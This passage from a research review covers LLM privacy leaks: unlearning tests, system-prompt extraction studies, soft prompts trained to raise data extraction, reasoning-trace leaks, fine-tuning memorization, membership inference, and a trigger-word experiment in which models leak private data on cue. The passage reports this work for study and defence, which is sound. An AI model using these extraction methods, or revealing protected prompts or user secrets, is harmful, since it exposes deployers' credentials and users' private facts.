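Plain questions translated into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of replies. The researchers measured leaks by word overlap with the true answer, which could miss a correct reply in another language, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

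### Does any method pass every test?

None of the methods in these studies has been shown to delete the data, and none has undergone all the tests on the same model and data. The table covers the methods with the most evidence.

| Method | Reading the probabilities | Further training | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Failed on private records | 2.5% or 80% of facts returned, depending on the version | Not tested |
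| Training on refusals | Failed on private records | 2% returned in one version of a related method | Not tested |
| NPO | Mostly resisted, with a faint trace | Vulnerable on hazardous knowledge | 72.8% judged to leak |
| RMU | Not tested on private records | 0% or 69.5% returned, depending on the version | 84.3% judged to leak |

NPO has the best record overall, but it still did badly on reworded questions. It is unclear, though, how many of the apparent leaks on those questions were guesses.

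Making unlearning more resistant to one test may make it do worse on another. When Hu, Fu and colleagues unlearned more heavily by gradient ascent, further training brought back less. When Hu, Tian and colleagues trained longer with gradient difference, the model's least likely characters revealed more. Both methods raise the loss on the forget set, so a developer who keeps unlearning until further training no longer recovers the facts could be making them easier to read from the model's probabilities. The deep versions of gradient difference and RMU came closest to removal under further training, so they are the obvious candidates for a combined test, but Song and colleagues didn't check their least likely tokens or test them with adversarial prompts.

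## Can a prompt block leaks and harmful answers?

A prompt can reduce leaks and harmful answers, sometimes greatly, but it can't prevent them entirely. Prompts work best when a capable model has to keep a user's private facts from a third party, and worst when the secret is in the system prompt. There is less evidence about instructions against harmful answers, and their effect was only modest in the clearest test.

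### How an instruction competes with other text

A written instruction enters the network as tokens before the user's message. The chat template marks which text came from the deployer and which from the user, but those markers are also tokens, and the same weights process the markers, the instruction and the message.

The instruction changes the scores of possible next tokens. Softmax turns any score into a probability above zero, so an instruction can make an output rare but can't rule it out. (A decoding rule that discards unlikely tokens can, but that rule belongs to g, not to the prompt.)

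Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with a secret, and an instruction makes the refusal's score 7 points higher than the secret's. At a temperature of 1, the secret's probability is 1/(1 + e^7), or about 0.09%. If the user's message narrows the gap to 4 points, the probability rises to 1/(1 + e^4), or about 1.8%, which is about 20 times as high even though the instruction hasn't changed. With enough attempts, a leak is likely at either probability.

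Later text can narrow the gap partly because of attention, the step in which the network combines information from earlier tokens. For each new token, the network computes a query vector q and compares it with the key vector k of each token already in the input. Each comparison gives a score, q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, so more weight on the user's message leaves less for the instruction.

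*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 200,000 cases each, combining 10 system prompts, 100 instructions to keep the prompt secret and 200 requests designed to extract it. When a model revealed its prompt, it had usually put less of its attention on the secrecy instruction, starting with the first token of the reply. The attention scores differed only slightly before softmax. On Llama 3.1 8B, 3.6% of the attacker's tokens scored zero or more, compared with 3.3% of the instruction's tokens. Because softmax is exponential, it turned small advantages like this into a large difference in attention.

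This shows that low attention to the instruction is correlated with leaks, but not that it causes them. The researchers also trained a short sequence of vectors to draw attention back to the instruction, and leaks fell. But the training also rewarded refusals directly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

Someone who holds the weights can leave out the instruction rather than try to override it. Hu and colleagues considered this so simple that they excluded prompt-based unlearning from their audit. They also argue that the method doesn't satisfy the right to erasure in European data protection law.

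That objection is weaker when the model stays on the provider's servers. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that unlearning private data makes sense only in that setting, because nobody can take the data back from people who have already downloaded the original weights. If users can see only the model's outputs, a prompt could in principle protect the data as well as fine-tuning does, provided it controls those outputs well enough.

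### Prompts meant to hide training data

*In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes the best-known attempt to make a model forget through its prompt, a method designed for models that sort text into categories. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to label film reviews as positive or negative and must now delete one review. The prompt shows that review with the wrong label, then a few other reviews with the right labels, and then the review the user wants labelled. The wrong label lowers the model's confidence about the deleted review, ideally to what it would have been if the model had never trained on that review.

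The researchers checked this with a statistical test that uses a model's loss to predict whether an example was in its training data. In 14 of 16 comparisons on Bloom 1.1B, a small open model, the test's results were closer to chance with their prompts than with gradient ascent. They also tried a question-answering task, for which they calibrated the test to wrongly flag 1% of examples the model had never seen. Before unlearning, the test correctly flagged 2.5% of the examples due for deletion. With a prompt covering 10 deletions, it flagged 1.4%, but the model's accuracy on the task fell from 72.2% to 60.3%.

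These models were leaking very little by this measure to begin with, so the task was fairly easy. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that the method mainly tests classification rather than knowledge, and that producing wrong answers isn't forgetting. Pawelczyk and colleagues left open whether the method would work for free-form writing or for large numbers of deletions. Gupta and colleagues later tested in-context unlearning and a method based on learned vectors on TOFU's fictional authors, and found that forget quality fell to almost zero as the number of authors to forget grew. They didn't try adversarial prompts on either method because both had already failed on plain questions.

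In-context unlearning also puts the deleted record into the prompt. This seems necessary because the method worked less well when the researchers used a random record instead. A provider that handled deletion requests this way would send people's data to the model with every query, and anyone who extracted the prompt would get a list of the people who had asked to be forgotten. Pawelczyk and colleagues list prompt theft among the risks still to investigate.

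Thaker and colleagues tried a simpler method, telling models to answer as if they had never known the *Harry Potter* books and not to mention having unlearned anything. They asked 300 questions about the series, and GPT-4 graded how familiar each reply was with the books. The instruction halved Llama 2 7B's average familiarity score, though a little fine-tuning cut it further. The instruction worked better on larger models and best on GPT-4, which mostly refused to discuss the subject.

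The same sentence badly damaged the performance of the smallest model, Llama 2 7B, on an unrelated task. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing. A similar instruction didn't change the replies about the TOFU authors at all. One possible reason is that the TOFU model had just been fine-tuned on those exact questions and answers and had learned most of the answers word for word.

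### Learned soft prompts

A soft prompt replaces written instructions with vectors. The network turns each word of its input into vectors anyway, so a developer can train a few vectors directly while keeping the network's weights frozen. The trained vectors needn't correspond to any readable text.

Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, trained a soft prompt to block memorized text. They fed the model passages from its training data and adjusted the soft prompt to raise the loss when it fell below a set threshold and lower it when it was above. This keeps it from predicting the passages too well without ruining the model, and a soft prompt of a single vector was enough to do it.

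They ran the standard extraction test on GPT-Neo 1.3B. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, measures how well the model predicts new text, and lower is better.

| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Passages extracted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 45.0% | 9.2 |
| Mild setting | 10.8% | 9.8 |
| Strongest setting | 1.0% | 10.8 |

This is a large reduction for a method that takes little compute, but the test counts only exact matches, so a soft prompt that changed just one token in each passage would score equally well.

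One comparison also suggests suppression. GPT-2 1.5B, a model of similar size that did not train on this dataset, completed 1.9% of the same passages, presumably because some of them also appear elsewhere. GPT-Neo with the strongest soft prompt completed fewer, even though it had trained on all of them. This is only a hint, because the two models differ in other ways.

Soft prompts can also be trained to increase leaks. When Ozdayi and colleagues did this, extraction of memorized text rose from 45.0% to 54.3%. They didn't test this attack against their defence, because training the attack prompt requires access to the model's weights, and anyone with that access can remove the defensive prompt.

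### How often applications reveal their system prompts

Many businesses build a chatbot by writing a system prompt for someone else's model. The prompt contains the product's logic and sometimes much more, and its author usually wants to keep it private.

Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They collected extraction requests already circulating among security enthusiasts and sent each request 10 times. They got system prompt content from 1,064 applications, or 89%, and the rate was above 80% on every platform. Where possible, they asked the developer to confirm the text was real. Otherwise, they required at least seven of the 10 replies to agree and two researchers to accept the result. A model can repeatedly generate the same plausible but false prompt, so a few of these cases may be false.

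About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had one, so this figure alone doesn't show whether such instructions help. At best, if all 136 had one, 80% of the applications with an instruction would have leaked (about 553 of 689), compared with 100% of those without.

Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked. Some revealed more:

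| Content of the leaked prompts | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Tool names, parameters and other workflow details | 5.1% |
| Private documents | 4.7% |
| Developers' names, phone numbers, email or home addresses | 2.9% |
| API keys, private server addresses and similar credentials | 1.6% |
| The platform's own rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

The 1.6% amounts to about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had pasted the key for a mapping service into the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could run up charges on the developer's account. All six platforms acknowledged the findings, and Alibaba and Baidu rated them medium-severity vulnerabilities.

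Rewording or moving a defensive instruction did not stop models from revealing their prompts. Yang and colleagues tried four published ways of phrasing or placing the instruction, and had a grading model score how much of the prompt each reply revealed, from 1 to 10. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four averaged between 5.6 and 7.1. Two methods that replace the whole written prompt with learned vectors scored about 1.1, but the model's usefulness score was only 4.4 or 5.3 with them, compared with 7.1 or more with the written instructions. The researchers' own method keeps the written prompt and adds learned vectors after the defensive instruction. It protected the prompt about as well as the two replacement methods and scored over 33% higher on usefulness.

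Those comparisons used small open models, but large ones leak their prompts too. *Just Ask* (2026) reports recovering the full or nearly full system prompts of 41 commercial models with only an ordinary user's access.

An attacker may not need a suspicious request to extract a hidden prompt. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* describes output2prompt, a method that trains a separate model to guess hidden prompts from the answers to normal questions. An instruction never to reveal the prompt doesn't help much, since the application is supposed to give those answers. The method should be better at recovering a prompt's instructions than an API key, which has little effect on the wording of an answer.

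### Facts that only some people should see

A personal assistant has to respect contextual privacy, which means sharing a secret only with the people allowed to know it. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy et al., 2025) tested this with 48 invented people and their roughly 32,000 emails, chats, blog posts and purchase records. Some of these documents contained secrets, each with a list of the people allowed to know it. For every message, the assistant searched the user's documents and added the closest matches to its prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation.

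Another model played someone who wasn't on the list and talked to the assistant for up to 10 rounds. In some conversations it asked about the secret directly, and in others it steered towards the subject. The researchers ran each test with and without an instruction to protect the user's secrets. The table shows how often the assistant gave away a complete secret when asked directly.

| Model | No privacy instruction | With privacy instruction |
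|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.3% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.6% | 10.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6% | 18.1% |

Across both kinds of conversation, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that the instruction, which was only about a sentence long, cut the average leakage rate from 15.8% to 5.1%. (A plain average of the published figures for the five models gives 16.2% and 6.1%.) It also reduced how often the assistants wrongly withheld a secret from someone entitled to know it, from 35.7% of conversations to 27.8%.

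With the instruction, Kimi K2 leaked the secret more often under direct questions and slightly less often under indirect ones. The instruction had no real effect on the search step, which fetched documents containing the secret in about 62% of turns with or without it. The model therefore had the secret in its context in most turns and had to withhold it each time. The study counted only complete disclosures, so its leak rates exclude hints and partial leaks.

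The most favourable evidence comes from *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It gave each model a private document, a task and a written privacy policy, then had it talk to another model that was trying to extract the protected facts. The policies ranged from a plain list of fields to rules that conflicted with the task, and the attacks from one direct question to impersonation, false authority and conversations of up to six turns. Across 7,852 test cases, leading models such as GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 withheld more than 99% of the protected facts and still shared most of what the task needed.

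Smaller models did much worse, and the weakest leaked over half of the protected facts. But larger models weren't always better. Apertus 70B withheld 57.8% of protected facts, compared with 65.7% for its 8B version. General ability predicted privacy better than size did. Across 20 models, scores on a difficult science exam had a correlation of 0.75 with the share of facts withheld. Some models were merely cautious. Llama 3.3 70B withheld 98% of the protected facts but also left out a quarter of the facts the task required.

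Zheng and colleagues found that models can withhold 99% of private facts, while Yang and colleagues found that 89% of applications leak their prompts. The figures differ partly because the two groups counted leaks differently. Yang and colleagues counted an application as leaking if any of their requests worked, whereas Zheng and colleagues reported the share of facts that stayed hidden in each exchange, so trying more requests can raise only Yang's figure. The attacks also differed. Yang and colleagues used requests that people had already found to work, while Zheng and colleagues had a model write theirs, and used the same Llama model as the attacker throughout the main tests. Zheng and colleagues also checked for leaks by searching the conversation for the text of each fact, so they could have missed one that the model revealed by answering yes or no.

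### Personal data in step-by-step reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can include personal data from the prompt even if the final answer doesn't. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) put invented personal details into the prompts of six models, under a policy that the models should not restate them. They then asked for the details 100 times for each of 11 types of data. In half of the experiments, they told the model to write its reasoning in numbered steps.

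On average, the models repeated the data in 52.3% of plain replies and 86.3% of replies with reasoning. OpenAI's o3 leaked least, but its rate rose from 16.8% to 63.7%. The increase was largest for some of the most sensitive data. For example, Llama 3.3 70B repeated social security numbers in 4% of plain replies and in every reply with reasoning.

The rates are high partly because the user in the test asked for the data outright, which directly conflicted with the policy. An ordinary conversation would produce far fewer leaks. The types of data also vary in importance, and the average includes names, which five of the six models repeated almost every time. The request for reasoning also demanded a fixed format, with a list of steps and a final answer, and that format may itself have weakened the policy. The experiment therefore shows that a rule can hold in one format and fail in another,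 but not that reasoning itself causes leaks. A developer who has tested only final answers should test the reasoning too, particularly if the service stores it in logs.

### Instructions against harmful answers

Thaker and colleagues also tested an instruction meant to block dangerous knowledge. They told the model to answer incorrectly if a question could help someone create a weapon, and used multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking as a proxy for weapons expertise. The table compares this instruction with RMU, an unlearning method that changes the model's weights.

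| Accuracy on | No safeguard | Instruction | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 48.7% | 31.2% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% | 39.8% | 28.2% |
| Hazardous chemistry | 45.8% | 39.0% | 45.8% |
| General knowledge | 58.1% | 46.1% | 57.1% |

With the instruction, the model lost 12 points on general knowledge, more than it lost on hazardous cybersecurity or chemistry. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have scored zero on the hazardous questions and lost nothing on the general ones. The instruction seems instead to have made the model worse at exams in general, with a somewhat larger effect on biology.

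This was also the easy case, because the researchers asked every question plainly and tried no jailbreaks. On the other hand, the model was small, and a multiple-choice score isn't an attack success rate, since a model that picks the right letter might still refuse to write out a procedure.

The POLAR-Bench results show that newer and larger models follow written privacy policies much better than small ones, and the same may be true of safety prompts. But a privacy policy gives the model information it couldn't otherwise have, such as which facts this user wants to hide. Alignment training has already taught most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, so a safety prompt repeats an existing rule and may add little against an attacker who has found a way past it. To settle this, researchers would need to compare attack success rates for the same model with and without the safety prompt,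 under both plain requests and jailbreaks.

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source, so that it follows the system prompt when a user's message contradicts it. The training uses examples of such conflicts and rewards replies that follow the higher-ranked text. In the earlier example with two possible replies, this should widen the gap between the refusal and the secret, and make that gap harder for later text to close. This is a form of alignment training, so it changes the model's weights. It makes written instructions more reliable but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them.

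It is hard to tell from these studies how much this training adds, because Yang, Zheng, Mukhopadhyay and their colleagues all tested finished models and didn't compare versions with and without it. The training also can't help when nothing in the conversation contradicts the system prompt. In one PrivacyBench example, a user chats about 1980s music and then mentions a friend called Alex, and the assistant gives away Alex's surprise party. The user never tells the assistant to ignore an instruction, so there is no conflict for a ranking of instructions to resolve.

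### What a prompt is good for

Prompts are still worth using. A developer can write one in minutes, change it the same day and remove it if it causes trouble, while fine-tuning takes data, computing power and fresh testing. Even in-context unlearning, one of the more elaborate prompt methods, ran on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, while gradient ascent on the same model needed an 80-gigabyte card. Thaker et al. and Pawelczyk et al. both suggest using prompts as a stopgap to hide data until the developer can update the model. Most people who talk to an assistant aren't attacking it, so a large cut in accidental leaks protects many users.

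The system prompt is the wrong place for anything that would do damage if a user read it. This includes passwords, API keys, private server addresses, other customers' records, staff members' home addresses and documents that the current user has no right to open. The application's code can hold a key and attach it when the model calls a tool, so the key never has to enter the model's context. Detailed rules for resisting attacks are a harder case, because the model may need to have them in the prompt to follow them. Whoever writes those rules should assume that attackers will read them too.

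## What new privacy leaks can fine-tuning cause?

When prompting isn't enough, a developer may fine-tune a model on the company's own records, such as support chats or medical notes. This can cause two kinds of leak. First, the model may memorize personal data from the records, though the amount in published tests ranges from almost nothing to about a quarter of the training examples. Second, it may get worse at judging what to share and reveal facts about its current user that were never in any training set. Removing names from the records helps prevent the first kind of leak but not the second.

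### Personal data that the task doesn't need

Suppose a hospital trains a model to read a discharge summary and write a follow-up plan. The summaries contain names, but the hospital has masked every name in the plans, so the model never has to write one. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz et al., 2026) tested whether models learn the names anyway, using 26,306 German discharge summaries containing roughly 30,000 names. After fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter, and counted how often it completed the name correctly.

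They also tried several ways to reduce the leaks. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Their unlearning method lowers the scores of tokens in a chosen set of names. For preference training, they used direct preference optimization to train the model to favour text with masked names over the same text with the names left in. In the table, usefulness measures how similar the model's plans are to the real ones. The figures for the tuned 1B models are averages over three to five runs, and those for the 8B models come from single runs.

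| Training | Usefulness (1B) | Correct names (1B) | Usefulness (8B) | Correct names (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.523 | 25 | 0.399 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 45.6 | 0.739 | 48 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27.3 | 0.715 | 50 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 | 0.635 | 51 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31.0 | 0.701 | 3 |

These counts are low for so many names. Without the first letter as a hint, the 1B model gave fewer than one correct name per run after ordinary fine-tuning. The untuned models got 25 and 83 names right, though they had almost certainly never seen these private records. Those answers may be guesses at common names or the names of the hospital's senior doctors, which are public. Fine-tuning raised the count for all four models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and lowered it for all three larger ones, so most of the correct names are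 weak evidence of memorization.

Szep and colleagues write that even the most effective methods reduce direct memorization by only around 40%, which matches the fall from 45.6 to 27.3 correct names with differential privacy. The 40% reduction depends heavily on one of the five ordinary runs, which gave 91 correct names while the others gave 29 to 36. Without that run, the reduction is about 20%. The number of different names fell only from 14 to 13. But 27.3 is close to the untuned model's 25, so there may have been little memorization left to remove.

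Preference training cut the 8B model's count from 48 to 3, far below what the untuned model could guess. The model had probably learned to suppress names in general. A test on the 1B model supports this. After preference training, its replies contained any name from the records 1,163 times with the usual prompts and 45,124 times when the prompt presented the task as data recovery. The untuned model produced about as many with the data recovery prompt, so most of these were probably common names, but the trained model was no longer suppressing names.

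Regularization, which penalizes the model for learning names during fine-tuning, backfired on the discharge summaries. In the only run with regularization, the 1B model produced correct names 6,841 times, though only 142 different names.

The clearest sign of memorization came from street addresses, which are hard to guess. Fine-tuning a model to classify about 30,000 synthetic financial documents raised the number of addresses it completed correctly from 577 to 990. The defences reduced classification accuracy more here. Preference training cut the number of correctly completed names from 3,601 to 2,616 but lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 79.2%. Differential privacy lowered accuracy to 74.8% and left 3,563 correct names. It can fail partly because it limits the influence of each record, so it gives less protection to a name that appears in many records.

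### Full fine-tuning and early stopping

Szep and colleagues used a form of LoRA throughout, which may be why they found so little memorization. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, changed all the weights and found much more. They trained models on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight passes, then gave each model 12 to 20 tokens from an example and checked whether it produced the next 20. On average, Pythia 2.8B completed 12.2% of the examples and Llama 3 70B completed 25.7%. A 20-token match is weaker evidence of memorization than the usual 50-token match, and some of the matches may be stock phrases.

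Developers often stop training when results on held-out data stop improving. In these experiments, much of the memorization happened before that point, so stopping then was too late to prevent it. Partial copying gave an earlier warning, because a model's output shared more runs of four to six tokens with examples it would later memorize than with examples it never memorized.

Slack and Al Moubayed tried stopping fine-tuning when an average of 20% of these short runs matched. Across six models, this cut memorization from about 18% to 8.3%, but task performance was 7.8% below the best result. Adding a penalty to the training loss for overconfident predictions of short sequences worked better, cutting memorization to 5.5% with task performance 5.0% below the best result.

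### How much does LoRA help?

LoRA usually reduces memorization. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts with each model and ran a plagiarism detector on them. When each training example appeared 20 times, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half of the outputs after full fine-tuning and in almost none after LoRA. However, the prompts were almost empty, and they leave stronger attacks to future work. Someone who already has part of a record might recover more.

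*Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Das, Kolling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predicted sensitive tokens from their training data, such as phone numbers and order numbers. LoRA protected these tokens almost as well as differential privacy did, and much more efficiently. Differential privacy can make training take up to 20 times as long.

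A model can also reveal that a record was in its training data without repeating any of it. If all the records came from one clinic, for example, this would reveal that someone was a patient there. Membership inference, which Pawelczyk and colleagues used, tries to detect such records. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests an attack set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts. On Llama 2 7B, the attack detected 99.0% of the training texts after full fine-tuning and 17.6% after LoRA. On the smallest GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%, so LoRA gave less protection on the larger model.

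A model that has learned less from its training data will also leak less, so a fair comparison of fine-tuning methods needs models that perform equally well on the task. *SOFT* (2025) trained Pythia 6.9B to the same performance with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The LoRA model still leaked less, though stronger attacks could compromise it. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that found LoRA "not a robust defense" when the models compared are strictly matched for usefulness. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced leaks further in both *LoRA-Leak* (2025) and Wang and Li's experiments.

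LoRA's small size probably doesn't prevent memorization by itself. A nine-digit number contains about 30 bits of information. The LoRA matrices in the earlier example, which adapt only one of a model's many weight matrices, have about 524,000 trainable numbers. Even at one bit each, these could in principle store more than 17,000 nine-digit numbers. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that LoRA didn't prevent memorization of personal identifiers after 20 passes over the data, and that its results were similar to those of other fine-tuning.

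*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) recovered details from LoRA-tuned models without knowing what the training data was about. The method compares the tuned model's probabilities with the base model's and favours tokens that training made more likely. At the default setting, a token's score is the square of its probability in the tuned model divided by its probability in the base model. A token that fine-tuning raised from 1% to 10% scores 0.1²/0.01 = 1, while a token that stayed at 30% scores 0.3, even though the tuned model gives it a higher probability.

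Researchers tested 20 models trained on synthetic documents about invented facts, and a grading model gave 16 of them an average score of at least 4 out of 5. A 4 required at least two specific details, such as names or numbers. The researchers also recovered a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom the model writing the documents had added to many of them unprompted. But the documents repeated the same facts many times, so the result is weaker evidence about leaks of information on a customer who appears in only one record. The method also requires the output probabilities of both models.

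### Does the task matter?

In older models, memorization depended strongly on the task. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) gave publicly available fine-tuned models the beginnings of training inputs and used a plagiarism detector to look for the rest in their outputs. The detector flagged 20.7% of cases for a news summarizer and 19.6% for a medical chatbot, but at most 0.3% for question answering, translation and sentiment classification. The researchers suggest that summarizing requires a model to retain more detail from its input than choosing a label does.

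Those models also differed in their training data and design. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained the same small model, T5-base, on the same clothing reviews, once to summarize them and once to classify them. The summarizer still memorized more. But much of what the detector flagged may not come from fine-tuning. T5-base's rate was already 14.0% before any fine-tuning, and it rose to 22.3% when the model learned to summarize news.

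Szep and colleagues found the most leakage from a classifier trained on synthetic financial documents, which shows that developers can't assume a classifier is safe. Their result doesn't refute the earlier one, because the financial documents differed greatly from the hospital records they used for other tasks.

### Models that recite their alignment data

Alignment training data can leak too. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data. When they gave the 13B model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, it wrote both a user's question and an answer. Models first see this chat format in later training, so the format may steer them towards data from that stage.

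The researchers compared a million such outputs with the 939,000 examples from supervised fine-tuning, using a separate model to score how close two texts were in meaning. One generated maths question matched a training question in its wording and correct answer, but all four wrong options were different. It scored 0.986 for meaning but 0.699 for matching characters, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9. They estimate that matching characters would have undercounted the extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

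That estimate may be too high for personal data, because a phone number with different digits isn't a leak, whereas a maths problem with different numbers can be as useful to a rival developer as the original. A model could also write a similar question because it has learned what such questions look like. Exact copies are better evidence, and Barbero and colleagues found some even from reinforcement learning. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers and doesn't directly train it to predict the questions. The model's probability of generating some training questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

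The extracted data was good enough to train another model. The researchers trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 filtered outputs, and it scored 60.5% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 61.2% after training on the original data. It did much worse at following detailed instructions, scoring 50.3% compared with 66.2%.

The study didn't look for personal data, but if a developer trains an open-weight model on real customer conversations, the same approach might recover some of them. The approach doesn't apply directly to closed models, because their users don't control the chat format.

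### Worse judgement about what to share

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's grasp of contextual privacy, which puts the current user's emails, files and stored memories at risk.

*Privacy Collapse* tested this with 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each paired with two replies that did the task equally well. In one example, the user asks about their last appointment. Both replies give the doctor, date and time. The "helpful" reply also mentions the user's back pain and offers articles about it, while the control reply only asks whether the user wants anything else. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on the helpful replies and another on the control replies.

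They then used PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 scenarios in which an assistant has come across sensitive information while doing a task. For instance, a bank manager asks for savings tips for a child's school project, and the assistant finds a customer's balance in the manager's notes. The table shows how often each model correctly judged that it shouldn't share the information.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After helpful data | After control data |
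|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

The paper reports an average relative drop of 70.2% after fine-tuning on the helpful data and less than 1.5% after fine-tuning on the control data. The second figure doesn't match the table, where GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B each lost 14–17% of their original score after the control data, and all six models lost about 7.5% on average. Even the cautious control examples therefore seem to do some harm, though far less than the helpful ones.

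The paper calls the helpful data benign, but the researchers had asked GPT-4o mini to write replies that crossed boundaries, for example by using information from other apps without asking. It is less surprising that a model trained on such replies would cross boundaries elsewhere. Ordinary datasets are a better test of whether a developer could cause the problem by accident. The researchers tried several, with these relative drops on PrivacyLens:

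| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same, with users' demographic details added | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| Customer-support conversations | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on school maths problems caused a drop of only 1.7%, so the content of the examples matters. The result for code is the strangest, because the code examples contain no conversation or personal details. The researchers suggest that the model learns to treat anything it can access as something it may show, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

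### Why a safety test would miss this

After the models were trained on the empathetic or customer-support data, their scores on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, changed by at most 2%. Their scores on a common-sense test stayed the same or improved, so a developer who ran only these two tests would have found no problem.

AgentHarm tests models with plainly malicious requests, so a model can pass by recognizing that a request is bad. In a typical privacy failure, the request is fine. If a user asks an assistant to email their landlord about a broken boiler, the assistant should write the email but leave out the user's divorce. That requires judging whether a fact is suitable for a particular reader. A model can lose some of that judgement and still refuse every request to help with a crime.

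Measurements inside Llama 3 8B fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, a preference for withholding the information appeared only in the model's last layers. After training on the helpful data, that preference disappeared and then reversed, while the signals that separated good from bad answers to common-sense questions hardly changed.

### How serious is the loss of judgement?

The PrivacyLens scores probably exaggerate how much these models would leak in use. The researchers asked each model a yes-or-no question about whether it was acceptable to include the information, and didn't score the emails or messages it wrote. Guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-4o mini's 1.6% means it said yes almost every time. Training on eager replies may have made it more inclined to say yes to anything. Scenarios in which sharing is appropriate would help to distinguish this from a loss of privacy judgement,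 but the paper doesn't report any for PrivacyLens.

A second benchmark, CIMemories, tested messages that the models wrote to someone on behalf of an invented user, with the user's stored facts in their context. After fine-tuning on the helpful data, scores fell by an average of 15%. This test is more relevant to real leaks, but it covers only 100 scenarios, and GPT-5 nano judged the replies. Two people checked 30 of the replies and agreed with each other on 93.3% of them. The paper reports that GPT-5 nano agreed with them in most cases but doesn't give a figure.

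All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models withheld more than 99% of protected facts in POLAR-Bench, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would change that.

Fine-tuning may do part of its damage by suppressing a model's judgement about privacy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to give helpful replies when a certain word appeared in the request and cautious replies otherwise. The models leaked more private information when the word appeared, but protected it about as well as usual when it didn't. At least in this case, fine-tuning left the better judgement in place and taught the models when not to use it. Putting up to 256 helpful examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, had no significant effect.

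Changing the training data reduced the harm. When the researchers removed the 10% of empathetic conversations that seemed to push the model's internal signals furthest from protecting privacy, GPT-4o mini's drop shrank from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half of the helpful office replies with control replies worked less well, reducing the drop from 98.1% to 65%.

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's judgement about what to disclose. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes training on about 700 synthetic examples that substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on PrivacyLens while preserving usefulness. The model was trained to reason explicitly about the situation and rewarded for sharing only what was appropriate, whereas training on the helpful replies in *Privacy Collapse* taught models to use whatever information they could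 find.

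## When has further tuning undone refusals?

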